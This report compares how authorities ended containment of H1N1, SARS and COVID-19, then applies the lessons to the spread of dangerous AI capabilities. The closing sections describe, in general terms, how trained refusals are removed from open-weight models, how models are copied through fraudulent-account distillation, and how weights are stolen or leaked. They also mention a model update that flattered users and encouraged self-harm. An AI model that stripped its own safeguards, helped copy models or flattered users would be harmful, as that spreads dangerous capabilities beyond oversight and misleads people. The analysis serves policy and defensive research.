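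In Xiamen, a city in mainland China, doctors admitted even mild cases to hospital, and health workers kept close contacts under observation for seven days. Shen and Niu (2012), in *Epidemiologic parameters and evaluation of control measure for 2009 novel influenza*, counted 91 cases up to 31 August and 1,323 afterwards, and concluded that containment greatly reduced illness. The figures are weak evidence for that, because schools and universities reopened on 1 September. The summer holidays may have kept the earlier count low as much as quarantine did.

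Stopping containment also makes the epidemic harder to measure. On 16 July, WHO stopped requiring countries with community-wide transmission to report individual confirmed cases, because finding and investigating them all took too many resources. The UK had ended routine laboratory confirmation two weeks earlier. Its reported cases first peaked between 22 June and 12 July, but some of the later fall may reflect less testing. In Rwanda, the share of confirmed cases from districts with an influenza surveillance site rose from 65% to 75% after the switch, which suggests that the authorities were detecting a smaller share of cases elsewhere.

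### What went wrong in the UK

In its containment phase, the UK aimed to slow the virus and to learn about it from the first few hundred cases. Staff traced the contacts of each case and offered them antiviral drugs. Officials advised any school with a confirmed case to close for a week, and often offered the drugs to a whole year group or the whole school. At first, staff also met every direct flight from Mexico, partly to reassure the public.

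The government estimated in its planning documents that border screening and travel restrictions would delay a pandemic by only a few weeks, even if they were more than 90% effective. Giving drugs to contacts would probably gain one or two weeks at most. Hine found that many participants believed the measures had slowed the virus, but that nobody could demonstrate it.

Containment was easier to justify as a way to learn about the virus. Data from the early cases helped ministers decide whom to vaccinate first. But this justification ends once planners have enough data, and the UK arguably continued past that point. Its total reached 1,000 cases on 13 June, and containment went on for nearly three more weeks.

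Hine concluded that the containment phase lasted longer and used more resources than the people running it had expected. Skilled staff who were meeting flights could not do more useful work elsewhere. The Health Protection Agency (HPA), which ran the response in England, had to build a containment service from scratch. In its own account of the lessons, the HPA acknowledged that nobody had developed triggers for starting actions or, "as importantly, stopping" them.

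The switch looked more orderly at the time. In *The best laid plans*, a commentary from that July, Cole called it "a predetermined stage" and no more a sign of failure than WHO's declaration of a pandemic. She was right that the government had always expected to stop containment. It had planned the next stage, in which doctors would treat people based on their symptoms without waiting for a test, but it had not planned how to tell when to start it.

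The UK also took the same approach everywhere, although the virus had spread unevenly. Hine thought this had made it hard to adapt measures to local conditions, and recommended triggers agreed across the UK that each area could apply when its own circumstances called for them. She also wanted the government to reconsider the word "containment", because people took it to mean that the disease could be contained when the aim was only to slow it. She still thought the response had worked well in most respects.

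### Geography without severity

The 2009 plans shared a more basic fault in that they tied action to how far the virus had spread around the world and were written for a severe virus.

According to *The WHO Pandemic Phases*, phase 5 of WHO's six-phase scale meant that the virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 meant that it was also causing community outbreaks in another region. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009. Earlier planning advice had been to stop isolating patients and tracing contacts at that point, because doing so would no longer be feasible or useful. But Rwanda had no known case for another four months, and it had good reason to begin tracing when one appeared. Rwanda could tell from the global phase that the virus was coming, but not whether local tracing would work. The local measures that WHO asked governments to monitor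 in phases 5 and 6, such as the availability of health workers and hospital occupancy, were more useful for judging that.

The other problem was severity, because British planners had prepared for something like H5N1. Early reports from Mexico suggested a high death rate, which made an intensive response sensible in April. Over the following weeks it became clear that most cases were mild, although by March 2010 the virus had killed at least 457 people in the UK, including healthy children and pregnant women. According to the HPA, the plans had not allowed enough for adjusting the response to severity, and the response suffered as a result.

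WHO had a good reason to ignore severity at the start, since the first cases are a poor guide to it. That reason doesn't apply to the decision to stop, which comes weeks later, when an authority knows more. Each week of tracing prevents less harm if the illness is mild but takes about as much staff time, whereas even a short delay in the spread of a severe illness may prevent a great deal of harm. The UK began vaccinating on 21 October, just as its autumn peak was starting, and with a deadlier virus another month's delay would have saved many lives.

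But severity is hard to measure early. Testing finds the sickest people first, so dividing deaths by confirmed cases overstates the fatality rate. Hine found that ministers had expected too much of modelling before there were enough data. She recommended work on better early measures of severity, including blood surveys, which can show how many people have had the virus without being diagnosed.

Australia changed its plan during the outbreak because the phase after containment, called SUSTAIN, was designed for a serious pandemic. It allowed for disruptive measures across the whole community, which would have been out of proportion to an illness that was mild for most people but dangerous for some. In June 2009 the government added a phase called PROTECT, which directed testing and antiviral drugs mainly to people at risk of severe illness.

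### How the plans changed afterwards

In 2013, WHO replaced its six numbered phases with four broader ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). It also separated the phases from national action, so that each government would act on its own assessment of the risk. The 2017 edition of the guidance kept this arrangement. This arrangement fixed the problem Rwanda had faced, but it left each country to set a stopping point in its own plan.

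The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted a framework in 2014 that divides a pandemic into six intervals, based mainly on whether cases are appearing, increasing or falling. A state can be in a different interval from the country as a whole. A companion framework scores the virus separately for how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people, first roughly and then again as better data come in. The 2017 federal influenza plan uses both frameworks.

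The UK's 2011 influenza strategy dropped the containment phase and the link to WHO's phases. Its five stages were detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery, and different areas could be in different stages at once. It also added a trigger that had been missing in 2009: the country would move from assessment to treatment on evidence of sustained community transmission, meaning cases with no link to any known case. But planners assumed that a new influenza virus could almost certainly not be contained, either at its source or on arrival in Britain. That assumption was reasonable given what happened in 2009, but it was a poor basis for planning against a slower virus such as SARS. The health department's 2026 strategy, which covers more than influenza, again includes containment at the start.

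Unlinked cases are a more practical trigger for ending containment than the number of countries affected, and Rwanda had already used them in 2009. A local health department can detect them, but only if it tests widely and asks each patient about their contacts. Sacramento County lacked the tests to do that in 2020.

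## What happened when governments held on or gave up in SARS and COVID-19?

The influenza planners of 2005 worked from simulations, although health authorities had stopped a real outbreak of a new respiratory disease, SARS, only two years earlier. During COVID-19, almost every government had to choose when to stop trying to contain the disease. Some stopped at the wrong time, and some stopped without preparing for what came next. A government can make either mistake without the other, and the UK arguably made both.

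### SARS and Toronto's second wave

SARS spread from southern China to about 30 countries in early 2003. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and on 5 July it announced that the last known chain of transmission had ended. About 8,100 people had caught the disease and 774 had died. Because SARS rarely spread before symptoms appeared, no government had to switch to mitigation. Each still had to decide when it was safe to relax its controls, and Ontario relaxed them too early.

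Toronto's outbreak, which began with a woman who returned from Hong Kong on 23 February, grew to 257 people in several hospitals, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Ontario ordered strict province-wide infection control, and Toronto's health department identified about 23,000 contacts for quarantine. Staff detected no new cases after 20 April. On 30 April, WHO withdrew its eight-day-old advice against travelling to the city.

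The hospitals waited until two incubation periods had passed without a new case, then began lowering their precautions on 8 May. Ontario relaxed its directives on 13 May and ended the state of emergency on 17 May. But SARS had been spreading among patients and visitors on one ward of North York General Hospital throughout April and early May, and nobody recognised it until 23 May. This second wave made another 118 people ill and killed 17.

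Waiting two incubation periods is sensible if staff would notice a new case. Here they missed cases, partly because protective equipment kept the ward's nurses and doctors healthy, so there was no cluster of sick staff to alert them. The sick patients also had no known link to earlier cases, and Ontario lacked a formal surveillance programme that could have found them. Staff started catching the disease once they stopped wearing protective equipment. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, concluded that relaxing the precautions had probably contributed to these infections. It recommended watching for fever and respiratory symptoms in hospital patients and visitors, especially after reported cases have fallen.

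Toronto could at least recover from its mistake. The city brought back the precautions, and WHO took it off the list of affected areas on 2 July.

### The UK writes its triggers

In 2009, the UK had no triggers for stopping containment. Public Health England (PHE), the successor to the agency that ran the 2009 response, tried to improve on this in February 2020.

Public Health England's *Recommendations on the continuing use of case-identification* (12 February 2020), written with university modellers, gave three possible reasons to stop tracing contacts: the work might become unmanageable, it might no longer be lowering R, or the tracers might be more useful on something else. In a serious omission after the experience of 2009, the team then left out the third reason because it assumed that opportunity cost was outside its remit and that extra money would be available.

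PHE could manage about 800 contacts a day, including people it was already following up. That was enough for five new imported cases a week. In its model, an imported case and the people it infected had a combined 66 contacts. Three more rounds of infection would bring the total to almost 2,000. PHE recommended building up to 8,000 contacts a day and stopping contact tracing if the epidemic exceeded that capacity, since by then the virus would be established in the community. It estimated that the additional capacity would last four weeks if R0 was 1.5, and two weeks if it was 3.

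A few days later, Public Health England's *When to stop contact tracing* (2020) estimated that the same tenfold increase in tracing capacity would extend containment by only five to seven days. That looks too pessimistic. A tenfold increase in workload takes about 3.3 doublings, so the estimate requires the workload to double every two days or faster. If it doubled every three days, the extra capacity would last about ten days. Tracing would still not have been a permanent solution, but ten days or two weeks would have been valuable to a country that had not yet prepared anything else.

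PHE proposed three triggers:

- the first case found through surveillance by family doctors that had no link to an affected country or a known case
- the first such case found in intensive care
- several chains of infection in the community that had reached a third round or beyond.

These were better than a count of cases, which PHE rejected because it would not show how far the chains of transmission had gone. They matched what Rwanda had done in 2009. But they depended on surveillance that could detect unlinked patients, and the UK's was limited. A patient with no link to an affected country or a known case did not meet the official definition of a possible case, so doctors would not normally test them. PHE acknowledged that more sensitive detection would require changing the definition everywhere.

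On 20 February, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, called the triggers sensible for *reviewing* whether to stop tracing, according to *SAGE 9 minutes* (2020). It also concluded that the country could already have missed cases. Two days earlier, it had agreed that tracing would no longer be useful once transmission was sustained, according to *SAGE 8 minutes* (2020). Neither PHE nor SAGE specified who would decide to stop tracing or what measures would start on the day it stopped.

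### The UK gives up community testing

On 28 February, the UK announced its first patient who had caught the virus within the country, by a route officials could not explain. This looked very much like the first trigger. Confirmed cases rose from 40 on 2 March to 456 on 11 March and 590 the next day, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to increase in UK case numbers of COVID-19* (2020). PHE had planned for five new cases a week, but there were 30 on 5 March alone.

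On 12 March, the government moved from its "contain" phase to its "delay" phase. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told anyone with a new continuous cough or a high temperature to stay at home for seven days. PHE stopped wider testing in the community and kept its tests mainly for hospitals. Civil Service World's *UK coronavirus testing capacity 'not increased early enough' to halt 'rampant' spread* quoted a letter in which MPs said the number of tests had fallen to 1,215 on 10 March. The MPs also pointed out that care homes could not get tests even for residents with symptoms, while the virus was spreading in the homes.

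The next day, SAGE discovered that there were more cases than it had thought, because its data were five to seven days old (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). A six-day lag misses half of all cases if they double every six days, and three quarters if they double every three. On 18 March, SAGE still thought a doubling time of five to seven days was reasonable. By 23 March, it estimated R at 2.6 to 2.8 and warned that London could run out of hospital capacity within ten days (*SAGE 18 minutes*, 2020).

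On 16 March, the UK government advised people to avoid social contact and whole households to quarantine if anyone in them had symptoms. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. For the four days before the 16 March advice, the UK had largely stopped looking for cases in the community and had done little to slow the spread beyond asking people with symptoms to stay at home.

### Was the UK too early or too late?

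The UK's official pandemic inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found that the country had switched away from containment too late. Containment had failed by 12 March, but the scientists did not advise abandoning it because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread, according to BBC News. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and thought it best to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett judged this approach wrong given the amount of virus in the UK. Waiting for WHO also repeated the 2009 mistake of tying local action to its global assessment.

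Others think the UK was wrong to give up community testing. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Public Health England had advised him there was no point in testing and tracing outside hospitals once the virus was spreading in the community, because effectively everybody was going to catch it. He called this "the wrong attitude". In *Coronavirus* (2021), two committees of MPs had already described the British approach as fatalistic and compared it unfavourably with East and South East Asia. They considered letting community testing stop a serious mistake, whether the cause was policy or a lack of capacity.

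The best defence of the decision is that the UK had very few tests. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry argued that seriously ill hospital patients had to come first because their treatment depended on a quick diagnosis. Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023) offer some theoretical support in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, which models how to divide a fixed number of tests between people with clear symptoms and everyone else. The harder a disease was to control, the larger the share that should generally go to people with symptoms. They also note that reserving tests for the sickest means giving up the chance to slow the spread by finding infected people who feel well.

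These criticisms are compatible. PHE's system was built for five cases a week, so by mid-March it could not have contained the virus through contact tracing, and continuing the effort would have achieved little. But the government could have built a larger system in February, and it could have started distancing when the first unexplained case appeared. Wise (2020), in *Covid-19*, reported that MPs called PHE's failure to publish its evidence for ending community testing "unacceptable". Hallett blamed flawed planning for the inadequacy of test and trace, which the Inquiry has made the subject of a separate investigation.

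### The disputed 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that England would have had approximately 23,000 fewer deaths up to 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than it did. That is a 48% reduction, which implies that about 48,000 people died in the first wave. The estimate comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London.

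In February 2026, the head of the UK's statistics regulator objected to how the Inquiry had presented the modelling. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) wrote that the executive summary was far too confident in stating that modelling had "established" the reduction, because the result depended on assumptions. His more important point was that Ferguson had confirmed that the model started *both* sets of measures a week earlier, the voluntary measures on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March.

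The Inquiry accepted the first point, and its secretary conceded in reply that "established" was too definitive (Connah, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). He said the scientific paper behind the estimate had not made the second point clear, and that the Inquiry had based its conclusion about timing on all the evidence it had heard.

That is reasonable for the conclusion, but the correction still changes what the number means. A lockdown on 16 March with no voluntary measures the week before would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. The estimate is better evidence for starting mitigation earlier than for a lockdown on any particular date. It covers only the first wave, and BBC News pointed out that the Inquiry did not suggest a lower total for the whole pandemic, in which 227,000 people died in the UK. It also doesn't show whether PHE should have kept testing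 in the community, because the model changed only the dates of the restrictions.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* found that earlier restrictions, when there were fewer cases, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. None of the UK's four governments had a plan for leaving lockdown when they entered it. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, accused the Inquiry of rewriting history by hiding how wrong the scientists were. He has a point about the advice on timing, although the Inquiry did find that the scientists had underestimated the speed of the epidemic. It also found that the government had hampered SAGE by not telling it clearly what the objective was.

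### South Korea keeps tracing

South Korea had 30 confirmed cases on 17 February 2020. The next day, a member of the Shincheonji Church of Jesus in Daegu, a city of about 2.4 million, became the 31st. By the end of the month, the country was finding up to 900 cases a day, most of them in and around Daegu.

PHE would have stopped long before then. Keeling and colleagues had estimated 36 contacts per case for Britain. At that rate, 900 cases a day would mean more than 32,000 new contacts a day, four times PHE's ceiling. South Korea was able to continue for two reasons.

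South Korea had prepared for such an outbreak after MERS, a severe respiratory disease related to SARS, infected 186 people there and killed 38 in 2015. The government created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency, and it approved the first commercial test for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 cases. By mid-March, its laboratories could process at least 15,000 tests a day. New laws also let investigators use mobile phone locations and card payments to find contacts. This was effective but intrusive, and local authorities published patients' movements, which sometimes let neighbours identify them.

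The outbreak was also unusual because more than half of the early cases were connected to the church. The government obtained a list of more than 200,000 members, contacted them to ask about symptoms, and tested most of those in Daegu. So although the number of cases was very large, officials had names and telephone numbers for many of them. South Korea is probably the best example of why PHE was right that a raw count of cases is a poor trigger for stopping.

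South Korea used mitigation as well as containment measures such as tracing. Daegu's hospitals filled up and some patients died at home waiting for a bed, so from early March the authorities moved people with mild illness into converted dormitories and training centres. They also kept schools closed and asked people to stay at home. New cases fell to about 100 a day by the middle of March and about ten a day in late April. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded roughly 900 deaths in a population of 52 million, while the UK, with 67 million people, had recorded more than 70,000.

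When the UK gave up community testing on 12 March 2020, it had 590 confirmed cases. South Korea had nearly 8,000 and was still testing. The UK had tested so few people that its count understated its outbreak more than South Korea's did. Even so, the comparison suggests that a country with hundreds of known cases could still have kept going at that point.

### Australia and New Zealand wait for vaccines

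Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in March 2020 and brought local transmission down to zero or close to it for long periods. Unlike in the UK, containment was working, but neither government wanted to keep its borders shut forever, and almost no one had immunity from infection. Both governments decided to hold on until enough people had been able to get vaccinated.

In July 2021, Australia's federal and state leaders agreed to relax restrictions in steps, when 70% and then 80% of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses. They took the thresholds from modelling led by the Doherty Institute, an infectious-disease research centre in Melbourne. The model assumed the Delta variant, which spread far more easily than the original virus. It combined vaccination with different levels of social distancing and of testing, tracing, isolation and quarantine.

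The results depended heavily on contact tracing. If Australia opened at 70% with only light restrictions and partly effective tracing, the institute projected about 386,000 symptomatic cases and 1,457 deaths in six months. With the best public health response it considered realistic, and still without lockdowns, it projected about 2,700 infections and 13 deaths. Tracing was therefore still worthwhile after the country reached the 70% threshold. Politicians and newspapers mostly quoted the percentage and paid less attention to its conditions.

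New South Wales, the most populous state, ended its lockdown on 11 October 2021, after its vaccination rate passed 70%. Western Australia, which still had hardly any local cases, planned to open its border on 5 February 2022, but postponed this by about a month when the Omicron variant appeared, so that more people could get a third dose. This was a sensible way to use a threshold, because the state had set it with one variant in mind and checked whether the reasoning still held when another arrived.

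New Zealand announced on 4 October 2021 that it would phase out its COVID-19 elimination strategy. It later said it would replace lockdowns with lighter restrictions once 90% of people aged 12 and over in every health district had received two vaccine doses. It made the change on 2 December, when the national figure was about 86% and several districts were well below the target. Coverage was lower among Māori, whom the government knew to be at higher risk. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, criticised the decision to go ahead.

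Both switches were less voluntary than the thresholds make them look. New South Wales had not stopped its Delta outbreak after more than three months of lockdown, and Auckland had been locked down since August without getting back to zero cases. Both governments had in practice lost containment before they stopped pursuing it. They kept restrictions that held the outbreak small while people got vaccinated, and they could do this because they had a date in sight.

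Omicron then made the plans obsolete within weeks. Infections rose far above any of the Doherty projections, contact tracing broke down, and Australians queued for hours for laboratory tests while shops ran out of home tests. Australia recorded roughly 10,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2022 and New Zealand about 2,300, many times more than in the two previous years. Still, most people had received at least two doses of an effective vaccine before they were exposed to the virus, and New Zealand's deaths from all causes from 2020 to 2022 were close to the number expected without a pandemic.

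### China leaves without a plan

China contained the original virus in early 2020 and for more than two years stopped nearly every later outbreak with mass testing, quarantine centres and lockdowns. The Omicron variant was much harder to contain. Shanghai spent about two months in lockdown in spring 2022, and by November outbreaks were growing in many cities at once. Protests broke out late that month, after a fire killed ten people in an Urumqi building whose residents had been living under restrictions.

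On 7 December 2022, China's government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. It had loosened some rules in November but gave hospitals and families little warning of a change on this scale. Fever medicines sold out, and hospitals and crematoriums in many cities could not keep up. In late January 2023, a senior Chinese epidemiologist estimated that about 80% of the population had caught the virus.

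About 90% of China's population had received two doses of vaccine, a higher share than in Australia when it gave up containment. But at the end of November, only 66% of people aged 80 and over had received two doses, and only 40% had received a booster. China used its own inactivated vaccines, which gave older people much less protection against Omicron without a third dose. It had not approved the mRNA vaccines that most rich countries relied on.

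Nobody knows how many people died. China's government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, a count that excluded deaths at home. A study in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* estimated 1.41 million deaths from December to February. Another, in *JAMA Network Open*, used obituaries from Chinese universities and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. University staff are not typical of China's population, which is another reason to treat the second estimate with caution.

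| | Main change | Two doses at the time | Deaths afterwards | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2021 (New South Wales) | 70% of people 16 and over in the state | About 10,000 in 2022 | About 400 |
| New Zealand | December 2021 | About 86% of people 12 and over | About 2,300 in 2022 | About 450 |
| China | December 2022 | About 90% of everyone, but 66% of people 80 and over | 1.4 to 1.9 million in two to three months | 1,000 to 1,300 |

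The last column compares recorded deaths with statistical estimates, so only the large gap is meaningful. China also compares better with the UK than its reputation suggests. The UK's 227,000 deaths come to about 3,400 per million, which is higher than the death rate in China's exit wave, even at the top of the wider uncertainty range. Three years of containment probably saved a great many Chinese lives but severely reduced people's freedom and income. The badly managed exit then undid some of the benefit.

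China saw the danger in early 2022, when Omicron killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong, a city of 7.4 million where most people over 80 had been unvaccinated when the wave began. That March, about 51% of mainlanders over 80 had received two doses. By November the figure had risen to only about 66%, while local governments spent enormous sums testing people who were not infected.

### Wrong time, or not ready

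We can test whether a government got its timing wrong by imagining a different date with the same preparations. Toronto would have done better to wait longer, provided that someone used the extra weeks to check the wards. Starting distancing sooner would have helped the UK. In China, another three months of the same policy would have moved the wave out of winter and away from the Lunar New Year holiday, which might have helped hospitals somewhat. But at the pace of the previous eight months, vaccination among the oldest would have risen by only about five percentage points.

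We can test for an error of preparation by keeping the date the same and imagining better preparations. For China, this makes a much bigger difference than changing the date. If nine in ten people over 80 had received three vaccine doses by 7 December, and hospitals had stocked up on medicines, far fewer people would have died in a wave that started on the same day. Similarly, the UK government would have lost little by ending contact tracing on 12 March if it had announced household quarantine and distancing at the same time.

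Poor preparation and bad timing are separate errors, but poor preparation also distorts the timing. A shortage of tests pushed the UK to stop looking for cases earlier than a country with more tests would have needed to. China kept trying to contain the virus because it was still not ready for the wave that would follow if it stopped. An authority may therefore be right to delay giving up containment, but it wastes that time if it doesn't use it to vaccinate, stockpile or train.

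China's figures also show that a vaccination threshold for all adults can miss low coverage among older people. China would have easily met a rule that allowed the switch away from containment at 80% coverage of adults. Australia's rule had the same flaw, but it did less harm because Australia had offered vaccines to older people early and most had accepted.

### How far geography and luck explain the results

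There are good reasons not to rank governments by their decisions, because their geography and travel links differed. New Zealand and Australia are remote islands that could close their borders almost completely. South Korea is practically an island, since nobody crosses its only land border. The UK is also an island, but it has heavy traffic to the rest of Europe, and later genetic studies found that the virus had entered it more than a thousand times by the summer of 2020, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Keeling and colleagues had warned that rapid imports could overwhelm British contact tracing, and no decision about tracing in March could have undone those arrivals.

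Luck mattered too. South Korea's largest early outbreak happened in an organisation with a membership list. Governments that held out for a vaccine in 2020 could not be sure one would come. If vaccines had taken five years or failed, New Zealand might now be cited as a country that shut itself off for nothing. Omicron was milder than Delta and arrived after most Australians had been vaccinated. If a more lethal variant had arrived that month, Australia's exit from containment would have looked reckless.

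Geography doesn't explain everything. China has land borders with 14 countries and Vietnam has long ones with three, yet both kept COVID-19 at very low levels through 2020. Geography is also less of a factor in comparisons within one country. Toronto had the same hospitals and the same virus in April and May, and the main change was in the precautions. Older people in China lived under the same rules as everyone else, but the authorities could have given them more protection through vaccination. The UK's position in Europe made COVID-19 harder to contain, but it had no bearing on PHE's decision to omit from its analysis the other work its tracers could have done.

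## How does a dangerous AI capability spread, and can it be called back?

An AI capability can spread between people who have no contact with each other. A developer may publish a model that has the capability, a competitor may copy it, or a thief may steal the model. Even if none of that happens, a smaller company will eventually be able to afford to build a model with the same capability. Only some of these kinds of spread can be stopped once they have started.

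### The falling cost of a fixed level

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why capabilities would spread even if every developer kept its models private. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. The cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021, a factor of about 200. Over that period, the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 4, while better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, the two trends give a factor of 160, which roughly accounts for the fall in cost.

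The same improvements let the richest developers build better models with the money they already spend. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to reach a dangerous capability first, followed by mid-sized companies and then individuals. This gives everyone else some warning. The leaders may also be able to use their better models for defence, though that helps less where attack is much easier than defence, or where extra performance no longer makes a difference.

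*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an efficiency gain of about three times a year for algorithms in general. If chips also keep improving at the earlier rate, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A level that cost $100 million to reach, as OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly did, would then cost about $1.3 million three years later and $73,000 after five. Costs probably fall more slowly for outsiders, because leading developers have become reluctant to publish their algorithms. Mosaic claimed that the cost of matching GPT-3's performance fell tenfold over two years, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year.

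Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar figure, 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and warns that the estimate comes from a small number of open-weight models over a short period. Across that interval, the price after two years could be anywhere from 2% to 42% of what it was.

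*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year because of new models, while the listed prices of existing models did not fall. So this kind of spread depends on developers repeatedly choosing to offer the capability, even though it looks inevitable on a graph.

Falling costs also weaken any control based on tracking chips, because inspectors have to monitor more hardware each year to catch the same activity. Toner compares this to a world where building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors there would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

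### What open release makes permanent

Publishing a model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. This is the only route that a developer can close completely, by not publishing, but the developer can't close it once the weights are out.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by taking it down, but people keep the copies they already have, and a repair reaches only the users who choose to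 install it.

The developer's monitoring also ends at release. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said that an attacker could run such a model "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

The refusals that developers train into a model don't last either. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that their safeguards hardly hindered it. Removing refusals from the largest models takes skill and computing power, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

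An open release can also make closed models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to find flaws in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one without a provider watching.

### Copying a model through its answers

A capability can spread through a model's answers, even if the developer keeps the model's weights perfectly secure. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and competitors can do it too if they can collect enough answers.

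In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, Anthropic's disclosures totalled at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies and described a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from.

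These accusations call for some caution because they come from American companies and the US government. SCSP itself notes that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that copying narrowed it. Chinese developers have also made engineering advances of their own. But capabilities can clearly spread this way, and that matters for containment because several of the accused companies publish their weights. A capability copied from a closed model can then be downloaded for free, without the original developer's safeguards.

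Unlike open release, distillation can be slowed while it is going on. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collected by 90 to 99%. It also accused Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.AI, of having copied the hacking abilities of leading US models. (Z.AI co-wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues.)

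### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole capability at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The provider's filters and monitoring don't cover the stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals.

A thief usually has good reasons not to share, so theft might give the capability to only one new group. A leak can spread it much further. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Sharing weights with a limited group contains them only if every member is careful.

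### Models that improve after release

Someone who already has a model can make it more capable. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little extra training and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above what was advertised. Tools also help. When researchers gave a relevant textbook or paper to a model that had never learned about biological threats, it could answer questions on the subject.

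A dangerous capability can spread without a new model release. If somebody publishes a technique that makes models better at hacking, everyone with a suitable model can use it that day. Toner lists this as one way her strategy could fail, because defenders would lose the time they were counting on to prepare.

A test at release therefore gives a minimum estimate of what a model can do. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most capability a well-resourced group could elicit from it, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model.

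### Can developers make safeguards survive release?

Much of the research on this problem tries to change a finished model so that it refuses more persistently or "unlearns" dangerous knowledge, with disappointing results. Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, none has withstood more than several hundred when other researchers attacked it. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

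Defences are also hard to compare because papers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering.

Filtering the training data looks more promising, since an attacker can't restore knowledge that the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The filtered models resisted thousands of steps of further training, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train them. But filtering had little effect when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss.

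Filtering training data may not work for hacking at all, though Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Filtering seems most effective when developers can remove a whole area of science. Attackers and defenders of computer systems need much the same knowledge, so a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be of little use for fixing them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for better unlearning methods. Tse and colleagues mention experiments in which developers train a dangerous capability into a separate part of the model and withhold that part at release. So far this has worked only at small scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding. Casper and colleagues don't expect any safeguard to be unbreakable. They hope to make tampering laborious enough to deter some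 people, which would delay misuse but would not bring a released model back.

### Where the comparison with epidemics holds

Acting early matters more with AI than with disease. A disease outbreak that has had time to grow is harder to control, but control may still be possible. With AI, one company can stop the spread before release by keeping the model file private, but no effort would find every copy afterward.

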